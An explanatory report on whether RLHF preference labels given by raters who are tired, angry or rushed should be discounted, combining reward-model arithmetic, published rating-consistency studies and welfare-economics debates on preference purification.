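# Should human feedback given while tired, angry or rushed be discounted in training?

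## How human judgements are turned into training signals

Developers train chatbots and other AI models partly on human judgements of their answers, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which answers they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of the method to work from 2011 that inferred a goal from comparisons between behaviours. The method is useful because it is very hard to write a formula for what makes an answer good. A rater is anyone, paid or not, whose judgement is used in this way.

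Raters judge in varying conditions. A rater might compare two answers to the same question at nine in the morning and prefer answer A, then pick B when the same pair comes up at the end of a long shift. This raises the question of which choice should train the model.

Studies have found reversals like this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge pairs of answers they had already compared, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Neither result shows that tiredness or mood caused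 the change. People also change their judgements because two answers are close, or because they never had a view. Ghafouri and colleagues give the second explanation for the greeting scores.

### From a comparison to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already trained on large amounts of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. Developers first collect preference labels, each of which records that a rater preferred one response to another for the same prompt (the question or instruction given to the model). They ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Many rating screens offer a graded scale, but according to Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the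 reply to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This removes the difference between a strong preference and a very slight one.

In the second step the developer fits a reward model to the labels. This is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score of a response. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices:

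P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing.

Fitting adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. A surprising label affects the gap more than an expected one. If the gap is already 1 in favour of A, another label for A pushes it up with a force of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. The tired rater's reversal therefore pushes nearly three times as hard as a label that confirms the morning's choice. With one label each way and no other evidence, the best fit is a gap of zero, so the reward model rates the two answers as equally good.

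Third, the developer trains the language model itself to produce responses that score highly. Without a limit, this would push the model towards odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from that of the starting model. A coefficient, which Liu and colleagues write as τ, sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, if one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are exp(1/τ) times what they were in the starting model. That is 2.7 times if τ is 1, and 7.4 times if τ is 0.5. A weaker penalty makes small differences in score affect the model's output more, including differences that come from an error many labels share. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains on the labels without a separate reward model, but it assumes the same Bradley-Terry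 formula.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

Much preference data comes from people hired to provide it. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a labelling company recruited 3,603 raters in five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. The median rater completed 67 comparisons. Developers can instruct hired raters, test their attention and send the same comparison to several of them. The raters work in shifts or sessions that someone else designed, sometimes against a deadline.

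Users give feedback in passing, by clicking a thumbs-down, choosing between two versions of an answer that a chatbot shows side by side, or complaining in the chat. These judgements come from the people the product is meant to serve, who have a real question and a stake in the answer. But it is hard to tell what a given click means. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) made the preferences of trained annotators the main reward and gave user behaviour a supporting role, because the user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five user signals, including emoji reactions and written comments, but ended up using only two to select training examples, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

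Complaints typed into a chat carry more information than a click, but that information doesn't always help in training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chat logs for such remarks. Training on what users had asked for, as well as on whether they were pleased, improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels that people give at work carry over to what users want.

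### What the records leave out

A developer who wanted to treat the morning and evening labels differently would first have to tell them apart. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), researchers can normally see the prompt, the responses and the label in a preference dataset, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater identifier. Datasets usually lack information about breaks, workload, time on task and the material a rater saw earlier. They also usually lack any direct measure of rater state, meaning the rater's temporary condition while judging.

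Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, is a well-known source of public feedback data. LMSYS (2023), the group then behind the site, released 33,000 conversations, each with the vote, an anonymised user identifier and a timestamp. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 conversations that also included each vote's position within its session. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes. Position is an imperfect measure of fatigue because the winning answer from one round becomes part of the conversation in the next, so late votes also concern different material from early ones.

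Clock times can mislead because they include breaks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which gathered feedback from 1,500 people, records how long each participant's survey session lasted. The average is 36 minutes and the maximum is more than six days, because some people stopped and came back. Participants in one dataset may therefore look slower than those in another simply because they were allowed to take breaks.

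Asking raters the same question more than once would help, since it can at least show that a judgement has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because they allowed this check. In more widely used datasets, the same rater seldom judges the same output twice.

### Noise and bias

Whether a tired rater's label does harm depends on the kind of error it contains. Noise consists of errors with no common direction, so its effect on the average shrinks as more labels are added. Suppose rested raters split evenly between A and B, and fatigue makes some raters ten percentage points more likely to choose A and an equal number ten points less likely. The expected share for A is still 50%. With 100 independent labels, the observed share will typically be off by about five points, and with 10,000, by about half a point.

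Bias shifts labels in a common direction, and averaging more labels does not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with assumed numbers. Raters in their normal state again choose A half the time, but now a fifth of the labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 points more likely to choose A. The overall share choosing A becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 53%. In a sample of 100 labels, those three extra points would be hard to distinguish from noise. In a sample of 10,000 they are clearly detectable, and the reward model will fit them as a reward gap of about 0.12 in favour of A.

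Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of content may make the same mistakes, in which case a large workforce yields less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each group, supply only about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the true correlation among preference raters.

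Random clicking also introduces a bias that collecting more labels doesn't remove. If 70% of attentive raters prefer A to B and a fifth of all labels are coin-tosses, the share for A settles at 66%. A still wins, but the fitted reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66, so the reward model underestimates how much better A is.

### What a developer can do with a suspect label

The single pair discussed earlier has one morning label for A and one evening label for B. The developer has five options, and if no other data are relevant to the pair, Bradley-Terry gives a definite result for each.

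| Treatment of the evening label | Fitted chance that the rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| Keep it at full weight | 50% |
| Delete it | Rises towards 100% |
| Halve its weight | 67% |
| Model the evening rater as half as reliable | 70% |
| Re-ask once and count all three labels | 67% or 33%, depending on the new answer |

Keeping everything is the simplest course, and it works well if the errors are noise and labels are plentiful.

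Developers already routinely delete judgements, though usually for signs of carelessness or disagreement rather than because the rater was tired, angry or rushed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgements over failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other abnormal behaviour. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset from paid raters, three to five people judged each pair, and the developers averaged the three most similar labels to limit the effect of outliers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in one dataset, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It remains unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

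Reweighting a label is milder than deleting it. The developer multiplies the label's contribution to the training loss by a number that reflects how much to trust the label. In this report, "discounting" means deleting or reweighting a label because of the rater's state when giving it.

Modelling the rater's state keeps the label but changes what the developer infers from it. Liu and colleagues describe a technique that multiplies the score gap by a reliability parameter for each rater. With a score gap of 1, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks the higher-scored response 73% of the time. At a reliability of 0.5 this falls to 62%, and at zero the choice is random. The standard version gives each rater one fixed value, so a developer would have to let it vary between morning and evening. Even then, it covers only judgement that becomes less consistent. A rater who prefers shorter answers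 when tired ranks responses differently, and no positive reliability value can turn one ranking into another. For that case, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the scores themselves depend on the rater's state, which requires far more data about states than current records hold.

Re-asking means giving a rater the same comparison again at another time. It requires an extra judgement for each pair, but a developer can learn a good deal from a small sample. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 75 repeats showed that the "slightly better" answers were unstable, and the researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on pairs with a clear preference.

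### Where human preferences still matter

By 2026, much training no longer needs a rater's opinion. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is correct and use the result as the reward. In other areas, developers have a language model compare the responses, which costs much less than human labelling. Liu and colleagues conclude that human feedback is still necessary for subjective tasks, where no program can check the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point to safety training, personalisation and evaluation as other uses for it.

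AI judges can also miss what a particular person wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers that drew on their stored personal details with answers that did not. A language model acting as judge predicted their clear preferences 59.6% of the time, against 72.8% for a reward model built from human labels. A rater's judgement is the only evidence of whether the tone, tact and amount of personal detail are right, and a rater might judge these differently at the end of a bad day.

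The three main ways to handle the two labels are to discount the judgement the rater gave while tired, angry or rushed, to count it equally with every other judgement, or to ask the rater again under better conditions.

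## The case for discounting

Someone who wants the evening label to count for less can argue in four steps:

1. A preference label matters because it is evidence of the rater's considered preference, meaning what the rater would prefer when informed, attentive and given time to think.
2. Some passing states, such as exhaustion or fury, pull labels away from that preference.
3. Many raters often share the same state and the same pull, so collecting more labels doesn't cancel it.
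4. Giving those labels less influence therefore brings the training data closer to what raters would prefer on reflection.

The first step is a claim about what feedback is for, and economists have debated versions of it for decades. The other steps are mainly factual claims, and there is little direct evidence for them.

### The preferences that feedback should reveal

The economist John Harsanyi defended the idea behind the first step in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. But people often want something because they have made a mistake, so he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in what people do, and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning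 or strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. He wanted policy to satisfy people's true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to choosing rationally.

Harsanyi's condition about state of mind matters most for raters. A rater can know the subject and read both answers closely, yet still fall short of his standard because of anger or exhaustion. The remedy is to consult the same person in a better state, so nobody else's taste replaces the rater's. But no one can observe a true preference. The morning label is at best a closer approximation to it than the evening label, and Harsanyi's definition gives a developer no way to check whether it is closer.

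### Grounds for setting a choice aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer something closer to a procedure. Welfare economics, their field, asks whether a policy makes people better off and usually answers by looking at what people choose. That method gives conflicting answers when the same person chooses differently in different circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel therefore describe each choice by the set of available options (X) and an "ancillary condition" (d), a feature of the circumstances that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the outcome is. Their examples include the order of the options, a default setting and the time at which the person chooses. For a rater, X contains answers A and B, and d could be "morning" or "evening".

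They then define when a person unambiguously chooses one option over another, which they write as P*:

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

C(X, d) is whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the set of situations whose choices the analyst accepts as guidance. Option x beats y if, in the accepted situations, the person never picks y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, so if x beats y and y beats z, z cannot beat x. They also prove that no other rule that respects every accepted choice can separate more options.

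If G includes both of the rater's labels, neither answer beats the other, because the rater picked each one once. If the analyst removes the evening situation from G, A beats B. Removing situations can add verdicts that one answer beats another, but it can't eliminate any.

A reward model, however, has to score both answers even when the labels conflict. If one label favours each answer, the scores are equal, and training leaves the odds between the two answers where the starting model had them. Keeping both labels therefore means that the starting model's existing tendencies determine which answer is more likely.

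A smaller G yields more verdicts, so an analyst might be tempted to throw out any inconvenient choice. Bernheim and Rangel's main ground for excluding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. The person may have attended to only some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, wrongly forecast the consequences, or learned too slowly from experience. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence of the misunderstanding from outside the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew or findings from psychology and neuroscience.

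One of their examples, from earlier work on addiction, involves a passing state. They argued that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards, and that it malfunctions when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would therefore judge the user's welfare by choices made away from those cues. By analogy, a developer who discounted tired raters' feedback on this ground would need evidence that tired raters misread answers, as well as evidence that they choose differently.

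Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone makes in a suspect situation and contradicts in a sound one. If a tired rater picks A without finishing B, then reads both the next morning and picks B, the first choice was a mistake. If the rater picks A again, the first choice was careless but correct, and deleting it would lose a good label.

When a choice is reasonably suspected but evidence is missing, they suggest classing it as "provisionally suspect" and checking how much the conclusions depend on it. A developer could do this by training one reward model with the evening labels and one without, then seeing where their scores differ.

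Bernheim and Rangel also consider grounds other than misunderstanding for discounting a choice. An analyst might keep only choices that form a coherent pattern, although any choice looks coherent if viewed narrowly enough. An analyst might also favour simple decisions, which people may process more accurately. They are more doubtful about following whatever a person usually chooses, because the person may understand the options best in a rare circumstance. By that reasoning, if a rater is alert for one hour and tired for seven, the labels from the seven hours should not be preferred just because there are more of them.

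### Whose tiredness it is

Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the outcome rather than as an ancillary condition, because how much good a meal does depends on how hungry the person is. They mention moods as another internal state that may affect welfare. Their test is to imagine that someone else makes the decision. If a planner picks your lunch, you are still hungry when you eat it, so your hunger remains relevant, but the circumstances in which you would have chosen no longer matter.

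*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) describes a man who orders lunch for a meeting a week away. He may order a salad if asked at one o'clock, just after eating, and a sandwich if asked at four, when he is hungry. His hunger while ordering has no bearing on how hungry he will be next week, so the natural reading is that it affects his choice but not the value of the meal. Bernheim notes, however, that an analyst could instead assume that the man cares about the act of ordering itself.

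The argument for discounting is stronger for paid raters than for users judging answers to their own questions. A paid rater compares answers to a stranger's question, and the people who later read the model's answers won't share the rater's fatigue. When a tired user rates a chatbot's reply, the tiredness that shaped the rating also affects which reply would have helped, so the user may be right to prefer a three-line answer.

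Bernheim narrows the grounds for discounting further by separating indirect judgements, about means to an end, from direct judgements, about things a person wants for their own sake. Suppose someone who likes bananas picks a yellow box over a red one because they think the yellow one holds bananas, but it holds pears. The choice of box is an indirect judgement, and it went wrong because the person misunderstood what was inside. The liking for bananas is a direct judgement. Bernheim sees no objective basis for overruling direct judgements, even when they shift with context.

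Fatigue could make raters miss information or change how they weigh it. A tired rater might skip the second half of a long answer and miss an error, or read everything but give more weight to brevity than they did in the morning. Bernheim's account supports setting aside the label in the first case. In the second, it supports keeping both the morning and evening judgements and accepting that they conflict. Harsanyi's definition could support discounting the tired label in both cases, since it requires a suitable state of mind as well as correct information. So even people who accept that labels should reflect considered preferences may disagree about which tired labels to discount.

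Bernheim also warns of a circle in many definitions of a mistake. Analysts identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that remain. A developer who deletes evening labels for disagreeing with morning labels, and then cites the morning labels as proof of what raters really want, has gone round this circle. To break it, the developer needs independent evidence, such as a record showing that the rater never scrolled to the end of the answer. (Bernheim himself doubts that people carry fixed true preferences in their heads at all.)

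### Labels without a settled preference behind them

The second step of the argument depends on evidence that labels can change even when the answers being rated stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues provide some. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decision-making to divide rating responses into four kinds.

| Kind of response | How it arises | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
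| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or the answer | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though perhaps a loosely formed one | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them seemed to have no opinion for the survey to measure.

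Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a feedback dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the scores differed by between 15 and 90 points, and by 35 on average.

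The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100, and a correct answer about burying a geocache that another rater scored 89 and 15. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a chatbot declined to take a side on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored the reply 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. They classed four as measurement artefacts, including one in which the chatbot only repeated the user's question and the rater scored it 1 and 47. They judged only one case to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

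These proportions describe only the 44 cases, which the researchers picked because they were inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own reading of the content to sort the cases. They tended to call a response a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the exchange, so all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk predictably ended up in that category.

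In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Three pairs made the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, but raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

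The study measured how consistently people rated harm, but did not measure fatigue, anger or haste. Age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people, so lasting traits are a poor explanation. Passing states could still play a part, though this result is not direct evidence that they do. In the statistical model, differences between harm topics accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between people.

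### How a shared pull reaches the model

The third step of the argument is that errors in unstable labels often don't cancel out. If they did, they would do limited harm. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, when a fifth of the labels are given in the same state, a 50% preference becomes 53% and the reward gap grows by about 0.12.

Training the language model can then enlarge the effect, because a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model turns a small reward gap into a large difference in odds. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the extra 0.12 in reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. If the model would otherwise have produced the two answers equally often, a three-point shift in the labels now makes it produce the favoured one 77% of the time, an increase of 27 points.

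The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 1, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.13, and the model produces the favoured answer 53% of the time, just as often as raters chose it. A weak penalty amplifies real preferences as well as errors, so a small bias makes little difference where people clearly prefer one answer. Suppose 73% of labels favour A and a bias reduces this to 70%. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model that favoured neither answer, the odds in favour of A fall from about 21,000 to one to about 4,800 to one, so the model still gives A almost every time. The bias has its largest effect on close calls, such as whether a reply should sound a little warmer or a little more direct.

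Raters who work together may also fall into the same state together. If a whole team has just worked through a night of disturbing material, a second label from that team partly repeats the error in the first, and adds less information than a label from someone elsewhere. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's estimate that 1,000 raters may be worth only 48 independent ones comes from a standard formula in survey sampling:

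N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group, and ρ measures how alike the judgements within a group are. In groups of 200, 1,000 raters count as 1,000 if ρ is 0, but as only five if ρ is 1, because everyone in a group then gives the same answer. At the assumed ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters count as about 48.

This overlap between raters makes the three-point shift harder to detect, but it doesn't cause the shift or make it bigger. The shift would be there even if all 1,000 raters were independent, as long as their altered states tended to push in the same direction. With 1,000 independent labels, the observed share is typically off by about 1.6 points, so a three-point shift has some chance of standing out. With the equivalent of 48 independent labels, the typical error is about seven points, so the shift is lost in the noise.

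The usual test of a reward model may miss bias introduced by tired, angry or rushed raters. Developers check whether the model predicts human labels that they kept out of training. If those labels come from the same raters in the same conditions, a model that has learned the bias will score well by reproducing it.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, less consistent PluriHarms raters tended to give lower harm scores. The study measured consistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same topic with how much random sets of that rater's scores varied. The 13-point gap mentioned earlier, with less consistent raters scoring lower, is based on this measure. Across all raters, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. If less consistent raters lean towards leniency, adding more raters of the same mix will not remove the lean.

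However, their measure can make careful raters look inconsistent, because prompts on one topic can differ in severity. A careful rater who gives a mild prompt about animal cruelty a low score and a graphic one a high score will look inconsistent, while a rater who scores everything on the topic at 95 will look very consistent. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect a difference between people who draw distinctions within a topic and people who condemn all of it.

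### A prediction about strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a particular direction for the bias. They suggest that raters under lasting psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and stay with it for a long time before suggesting anything practical. They make five predictions:

1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
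2. Models trained on such labels show this style most strongly when a prompt concerns trauma, loneliness or loss, and least when it asks for neutral information.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and become more alike on neutral ones.
4. When a user is in distress, affected models offer far more validation for each piece of advice or redirection than other models do.
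5. When a prompt lies between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively and give fewer formulaic refusals.

All of this remains a hypothesis, and the 20%, the 15 points and the correlation of 0.1 are illustrative. No one has measured them in preference raters. The evidence of strain among data workers comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people spend long periods with violent or abusive material. Strain could affect preference labels if the same workers also rate preferences, or if the conversations raters compare are distressing. Public records do not show how often either happens.

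Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Even a positive result would leave the cause uncertain, since the mix of tasks may change as a rater's exposure builds up. The other four concern how models behave, and a company could produce the same behaviour by designing a warm chatbot or giving it suitable instructions. The proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts. It could show whether the measures of emotional style work, but not whether that style came from tired or distressed people.

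The hypothesis would lose support if preference labels stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for topic, model version and changes in the rating instructions, or if individual raters showed no drift within a session.

### Whether discounting improves the data

If a developer could identify every label in the worked example that came from an altered state, deleting those labels would move the expected share for A from 53% back to 50%. It would also leave a fifth fewer labels, which would increase random error by about 12%. The net benefit depends on how many labels bear on the same question. With 100 labels, deletion reduces the typical total error only from 5.8 points to 5.6. With 10,000, it reduces the error from 3.0 points to 0.6. Below about 70 labels, keeping them all is more accurate. As a compromise, the developer could halve the weight of the suspect labels, which would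 bring the expected share to 51.7%.

Discounting is most promising for general matters, such as how much sympathy to show, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once and a developer may have thousands of relevant labels. However, the calculation assumes that the developer finds the right labels and that the remaining ones are otherwise similar. If the deleted labels are no more biased than those that stay, the share remains at 53% and the developer has discarded a fifth of the data without any benefit.

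The closest thing to a trial on real ratings is a simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues. They repeatedly drew panels of five PluriHarms raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half. The earlier figure, that filtering flips 18.6% of verdicts, appears to come from this simulation. In their more detailed account, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only consistent raters voted and on 11 when only inconsistent raters voted, so the 18.6% may combine the two. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone would change about 11% of verdicts.

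Either figure shows that the choice of raters makes a real difference to a safety dataset. But Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent standard of harm to compare the new verdicts with, and they did not train reward models on the filtered and unfiltered ratings, so they did not show that the new verdicts are better.

Consistency is also an imperfect guide to the bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions cannot expose a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater gives the same answer every time. Nor can they expose someone who has been under strain for months and steadily prefers comforting replies. A consistency filter would keep that person's labels and might delete those of a rater who was exhausted on only one of two evenings.

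## The case for counting every label equally

Counting every label equally is the simplest option, and it can also be defended on principle. One argument is that no passing state is a better guide to what a person wants than any other, so nobody has grounds for preferring a label given while rested to one given while tired. Another is that many users of AI models are tired or in a hurry, and a model trained only on rested judgement may not suit them.

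### Whether some states reveal real preferences

The first argument comes from a dispute among economists and philosophers about consumers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise how many economists handle inconsistent choices. These economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake, which comes close to Harsanyi's idea of a true preference. Infante and colleagues call this method preference purification and consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach a close relative of it.

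One of their examples is a 1998 field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which resembles Bernheim's story of the man who orders lunch a week ahead. Workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The pattern looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice. Similarly, a conflict between a rater's morning and evening labels doesn't show which label is wrong.

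To say that the workers really wanted apples, an economist has to assume that they had a settled ranking of snacks and that hunger kept them from acting on it. Infante and colleagues compare this to a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They don't claim that economists believe people are built this way, but they argue that purification only works if people are, and that there is no psychological evidence for it. Psychologists can explain the snack choices by attention. Hungry people picture how filling a food is more vividly and give that more weight, while people who have just eaten attend to other things. Calling one of these patterns of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

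Even a person who reasoned perfectly might not choose the same thing every time. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, a man with flawless reasoning, memory and self-control who is otherwise identical to an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but there may be no formula for how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If his reasoning doesn't settle the question and he feels drawn to the more prominent item, he can take it without breaking any rule of logic. A rater with unlimited energy could be in the same position when choosing between a warmer answer and a shorter one.

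### Hausman's reply and a later defence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues had criticised, defended purification for some cases. In *On the Econ within* (2016), he questioned their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of trying to satisfy them. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic models.) His example is someone who cares about health and appearance and deeply regrets occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude that this person prefers fruit to cake, without imagining a rational agent inside them. The equivalent for a rater would be regretting last night's label.

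In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied to Hausman that regret depends on circumstances too. Joe regrets the cake when he stands in front of a mirror and isn't hungry. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self doesn't settle the matter, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked. A developer who asks rested raters whether they stand by their evening labels has the same problem, since tired raters might also disown their morning labels.

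Later defenders of purification rely on structural rationality, which means that a person's beliefs, wishes and intentions fit together, however they arose. On this view, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have after the fewest changes needed to make their attitudes consistent. If Joe wants to stay healthy and believes that this requires eating fruit, but still intends to eat cake, replacing that one intention makes him consistent. This defence doesn't depend on an inner agent, because it sets a standard for attitudes and makes no claim about how the mind works.

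But Joe would also become consistent if he stopped caring about his health. Likewise, a developer can reconcile a rater's two labels by changing either one. Defenders suggest breaking the tie with outside evidence, such as the general knowledge that health is good for people. For a pair of chatbot answers, that could be evidence that one helps users more, but then the developer is choosing between the labels based on that evidence rather than on the rater's state.

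Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that rational people should have consistent preferences, but argues that there may be several equally good ways to become consistent. Someone choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside may have no exact view of how much space is worth an extra half-hour of travel. They ought to settle on one flat and stop changing their mind, but their wishes don't determine which. An economist who chooses for them is likely to bring in values of their own, such as a liking for healthy options. A developer who always sides with the morning label similarly risks bringing in their own values.

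Abrahamson (2024) argues in *Permissible preference purification* that whether economists may correct a choice depends on why it varied. That leaves room to correct a label when a tired rater missed a factual error, but it does not justify correcting every tired rater's labels.

### What the critique supports

Sugden proposes ranking the sets of options open to people instead of the things they choose. Under this "opportunity criterion", people are better off if they keep all their existing options and gain new ones, whatever they then choose. Thoma (2021) concludes in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that the critique of purification succeeds against economists who claim to find a complete ranking that holds in every context, but does not justify a change as radical as Sugden's. Bernheim and Rangel's method survives the critique if an economist treats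 each conflicting choice as one acceptable way of weighing what the person cares about, and overrules a choice only on clear evidence of a mistake.

The opportunity criterion would also be of limited use in training. It favours a short answer with a button for more detail over the short answer alone, because the user gains an option and loses nothing. But it can't rank a short answer against a long one, and a reward model has to make that kind of comparison.

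Thoma's version of Bernheim and Rangel's method gives a developer a reason to keep both the morning and evening labels, but not a way to decide how much weight each should have. If every label counts equally, each state's influence is proportional to the number of labels raters gave in it. If a company collects nine morning labels for every evening one, morning judgement dominates, even though nobody has shown that it is better. Equal counting therefore needs a further reason to accept that mix of states, which the second argument is meant to provide.

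### A nurse at the end of a night shift

Suppose a nurse comes off a night shift and asks a chatbot how to get back to sleeping at night. She sees two accurate answers, one three lines long and the other a full page that explains the reasons. She chooses the shorter answer, though on a day off she would choose the longer one.

A rater who chooses a three-line answer after a shift isn't making a mistake if three lines are all she has the energy to use. But her preference depends on her state, so it would be wrong to give everyone three-line answers because of it.

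Suppose nurses are exhausted 30% of the time when they ask this question. When exhausted, 90% prefer the short answer, but only 20% do when rested.

| Answer the chatbot gives | Exhausted nurses who get their preferred answer | Rested nurses who get it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 10% | 80% | 59% |
| Always short | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| Short to exhausted nurses, long to rested ones | 90% | 80% | 83% |

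If the labels come in the same proportions as the conversations, 59% of them favour the long answer. Deleting the labels from exhausted nurses raises this to 80%. The long answer wins either way, and a model that always gives it fails nine in ten exhausted nurses. Deletion also hides this failure, because the long answer then appears to please 80% of nurses when it pleases only 59%. Keeping every label can fail rested nurses instead. If exhausted nurses supplied 60% of the labels, the short answer would win with 62%, and most rested nurses would get an answer they didn't want.

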